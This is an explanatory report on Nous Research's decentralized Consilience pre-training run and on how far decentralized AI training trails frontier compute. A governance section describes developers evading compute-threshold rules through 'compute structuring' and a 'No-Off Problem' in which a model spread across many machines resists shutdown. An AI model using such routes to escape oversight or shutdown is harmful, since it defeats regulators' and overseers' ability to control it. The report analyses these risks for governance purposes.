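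That pattern suggests that Consilience learned a fair amount about everyday situations but little school science. A poor optimizer would more likely have lowered its scores on every test. DeMo's disadvantage in Sarfi and colleagues' experiment also seems too small to explain the whole result. If DeMo wasted three-quarters of Consilience's computing, Consilience would still have had about as much effective computing as INTELLECT-1 and nearly as much as LLaMA-2-7B, yet it scored well below both. However, this calculation applies a result from a 512-million-parameter model to one about 80 times larger, and DeMo's disadvantage could grow with size.

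Nous's next steps also suggest that the data limited the model's quality, since the mixtures it went on to test included DCLM and collections of educational web pages, code and mathematics. Those experiments could show how much the model improves with better data, but measuring any loss of quality from using DisTrO in pre-training would require training a second model of several billion parameters from scratch, on the same data and schedule, with a well-tuned AdamW.

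## How far decentralized training is from the frontier

Better data might have raised Consilience's scores, but not to the level of the best models. Frontier models, the most capable and most heavily trained at a given time, take far more computing power than anyone has yet assembled over the internet. Nous Research presented Psyche as a way to narrow that gap, writing in its Hermes 4.3 announcement that the network could dramatically reduce the cost of training "frontier level models".

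In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, listed Consilience, INTELLECT-1 and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research as the three largest pre-training runs over the internet. These runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4.

### The size of the gap

The 1,000-fold figure is a round number. Epoch AI estimated that the three runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4's, which implies that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

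| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Grok 4's computing as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience, last public checkpoint | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Consilience, as planned | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 100 |

If Consilience had trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would still have used only a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. That is about a quarter of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI gives as the rough scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3, from the previous generation of frontier models.

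Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Extrapolating at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model in December 2026. If that is about right, a finished Consilience would have used about 1/1,000 of the compute of a current frontier model, and the version Nous released used about 1/17,000.

The amount of computing used in training is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, because better methods and chips let later models achieve more with the same budget. Epoch AI expects these gains to keep decentralized models from trailing too far behind, but the frontier companies benefit from the same gains.

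### When the two might meet

Decentralized training has grown faster than frontier training. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

The arithmetic is roughly right. If decentralized training grows 20-fold a year and frontier training grows fivefold, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, so a 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close and a 2,000-fold gap five and a half. The estimate depends more on the growth rate than on which gap is used. At 20-fold a year, a 600,000-fold increase takes 4.4 years. If it took five full years, the rate was about 14-fold a year, and catching up would take more than six years.

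Early growth was also easier because the first runs were so small. In one early project, volunteers spent 22 days training a model with 72.5 million parameters, about 550 times fewer than Consilience. If the largest decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year from their 2025 size, they would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, used about a twentieth of that, within the range Epoch AI had already reported. Covenant-72B is only one project and cannot disprove the trend, but it gives no sign that the trend has continued.

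### Whether the internet could carry a frontier run

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to stop decentralized training from growing. INTELLECT-1 reduced traffic only by having its nodes exchange updates every 100 steps and round each number from 32 bits to 8. Rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut traffic by another factor of eight, so the same connections could support a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so training would take 64 times as much computing. Sending updates while training continues could double the model's size again and quadruple the computing.

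Together these steps would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still about 30 times less than Grok 4. Going further would probably require other methods, such as Pluralis's, which splits the model itself between nodes. No machine then has to hold every parameter, which would remove the memory barrier that kept gaming cards out of Consilience's training. Splitting also becomes more practical as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Pluralis has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, one of them on a volunteer network.

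Adding nodes makes training less efficient, however. With DiLoCo, which INTELLECT-1 used, going from one node to eight hurts the model as much as cutting its training compute by a third. If that pattern held, a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI acknowledged that many of these techniques have not been tested at large scale or in combination. Its verdict that frontier-scale decentralized training is "likely feasible" is based on finding no technical barrier, not on a demonstration.

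### Where the computers would come from

Epoch AI's main doubt is whether a decentralized project could gather enough computers, and it used three comparisons to estimate how many.

The world has AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centers hold about 300,000, so a decentralized network that used 2% of this capacity would match the largest site. Many chips sit idle for long periods, but Epoch AI thought decentralized projects could get access to only a fraction of them and found it hard to say how large.

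Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, shows how much computing power people will donate. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which over 100 days would amount to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate is generous. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, put the peak at half that speed and noted that it was temporary, driven by a rush of volunteers to help with coronavirus research in March 2020. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also warns against applying the figure directly to AI, which involves very different calculations. If training achieved 30% of the peak speed, the share Epoch AI assumes for data centers, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Nous had planned for Consilience.

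Bitcoin's payments to miners have led them to acquire equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would build a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Long, who works at Pluralis, compared electricity use instead. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. He concluded that a network with the right rewards could gather far more computing power than any company.

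But AI equipment costs much more per watt than mining equipment. Epoch AI's plan for a ten-gigawatt training network implies about $24 billion per gigawatt for buildings and chips, so 17 gigawatts would cost around $400 billion. Bitcoin can also pay strangers safely because checking a miner's answer takes almost no work, while Psyche has no comparably easy way to check training.

Epoch AI used Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It thought the current growth could last three to six years. At its own estimated growth rate of 20-fold a year, however, a 50-fold margin would last 16 months and a 5,000-fold margin under three years. By then the frontier would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 16 times more than the Bitcoin-sized network could provide. This strengthens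 Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

Frontier companies can also spread training across sites with much better connections. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt plan links 23 data centers with 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the typical home upload speed, yet the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

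### The case for a network that never catches up

Jack Clark accepted most of Epoch AI's analysis but thought decentralized training could matter without reaching the frontier. In *Import AI 439*, Clark (2026) called it "a political technology". By his count, about five companies can afford to train a competitive model, and no university, government or independent group is training one. Pooling computers would give those groups a way to do it, so he expected the implications to grow as decentralized training got closer to the frontier.

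In *ImportAI 449*, Clark described Covenant-72B as "a meaningful win" for training coordinated by a blockchain, but "a long way from the frontier". About 20 participants trained it on eight chips each, roughly 160 in total, whereas frontier models take tens to hundreds of thousands. He thought people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

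His count of 160 chips casts doubt on one of Epoch AI's more encouraging figures. Epoch AI credited Covenant AI's network with 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, only about 300 times less than a frontier data center. A network of 160 chips could reach that rate only if each ran at more than twice the maximum speed of an Nvidia B200 at the usual 16-bit precision. Either the network had many more chips when Epoch AI measured it, or the gap was wider than 300-fold.

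Clark could imagine decentralized models becoming common on phones and other personal devices, while proprietary models ran in the cloud. Epoch AI expected that decentralized training could produce larger open models, which anyone can download, even if they trailed the frontier. These are more realistic goals for Psyche, but it would have to compete with the open models that large companies already give away. Consilience scored below a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so it would not have beaten them.

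The argument for decentralized training would become stronger if those companies stopped releasing their models. Long expected them to, because a company cannot keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make. He proposed paying participants with shares in a model and splitting it across their machines so that nobody could copy it, which means his models would not be open either. If anyone could copy the model, a data center could run it more cheaply and the shares would lose their value. Nous publishes its models, so it cannot use such shares to persuade people to contribute computers.

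### Why governance researchers are watching

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training's need for enormous data centers. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and few companies can afford them. Governments can find such sites, require their owners to report large runs and, in an emergency, order a shutdown. Epoch AI pointed out that many of these proposals would be less effective if developers could train frontier models on thousands of scattered computers.

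*Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes how a developer might use the same techniques to avoid notice. Some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. For example, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that each saw only a small job, a tactic known as compute structuring. The companies might recognize the pattern of data passing between the parts, but only if they shared information. INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated just once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide could make the intervals longer and less regular.

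Consilience posed little difficulty of this kind. Nous announced the run, approved the participants and coordinated them on a public blockchain. Even training on the full 20 trillion tokens would have used only about half the computation set as the EU's threshold. A permissionless network that paid its members would be harder to control, and Long considered this the greatest risk in his own proposal. In what he called the "No-Off Problem", a model spread across many owners' machines keeps running as long as enough machines stay connected, and owners who profit from it have a reason to keep them connected.

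Psyche's unsolved problem of checking work has a safety advantage. Long suggested that outsiders could halt a dangerous training run by joining a network that checked only some of the work and sending bad updates. Perfect checking would remove that option and might leave physical disruption of the network as the only way to stop the run. He still argued that decentralization would reduce risk overall, because the training data would be public, many people would share control, and companies would have less reason to race each other. That argument depends on participants choosing caution over income, which his No-Off Problem puts in doubt.

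*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is more measured. It expects the large cloud companies to keep leading, since they can quickly adopt any technique that works, and export controls on chips to remain useful. It also lists benefits, including less concentrated power and the chance to train on private data without handing it to a central company. Decentralized models are far behind on current figures, and the paper suggests that governments may not need to intervene if that continues and defenses against misuse improve.

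### What Nous did next

In January 2025 Nous Research planned to pre-train, fine-tune and serve its next generation of models on Psyche. It has done only part of this. Hermes 4.3, released in late 2025 and built on a ByteDance model, is the latest production model known to have come from the network. Nous does not appear to have pre-trained a successor to Consilience. The release list on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page includes no new base model, and its newest entry, from February 2026, is the agent itself.

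Psyche has not closed, and Nous Research still listed it among its products in August 2026. Nous Research's forum page *Updates and Discussions on Training Runs on Psyche Network* links to a February 2026 post introducing a section for contributing computers. That post had nine views and no replies. This is thin evidence of activity and does not establish that Psyche is training a model now.

Nous also continues to study pre-training. Distill Intelligence's *Nous Research introduces Token Superposition Training for efficient LLM pretraining* describes a method that combines tokens into groups early in training and completes training two to three times faster with the same number of operations. The method could make a future base model cheaper to train, whether on Psyche or in a single data center.

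Nous has moved its commercial effort to its Hermes agent and raised its October 2026 funding round to support it. In July, while Nous was negotiating the round, The Block linked it to developers' growing interest in the agent.

Nous's newest model also builds on another company's work. *Introducing Arete-27B* (November 2026) describes how Nous Research post-trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values". On a test of 803 politically sensitive questions, an AI judge classified 22% of the original model's answers as adopting the Chinese state's account, compared with 0.9% of Arete's. Nous chose the Alibaba model partly because it was the best-performing model that people could run on their own machines, a role Nous had once intended for Consilience. Nous thanked "companies like Alibaba" for providing "the raw materials".
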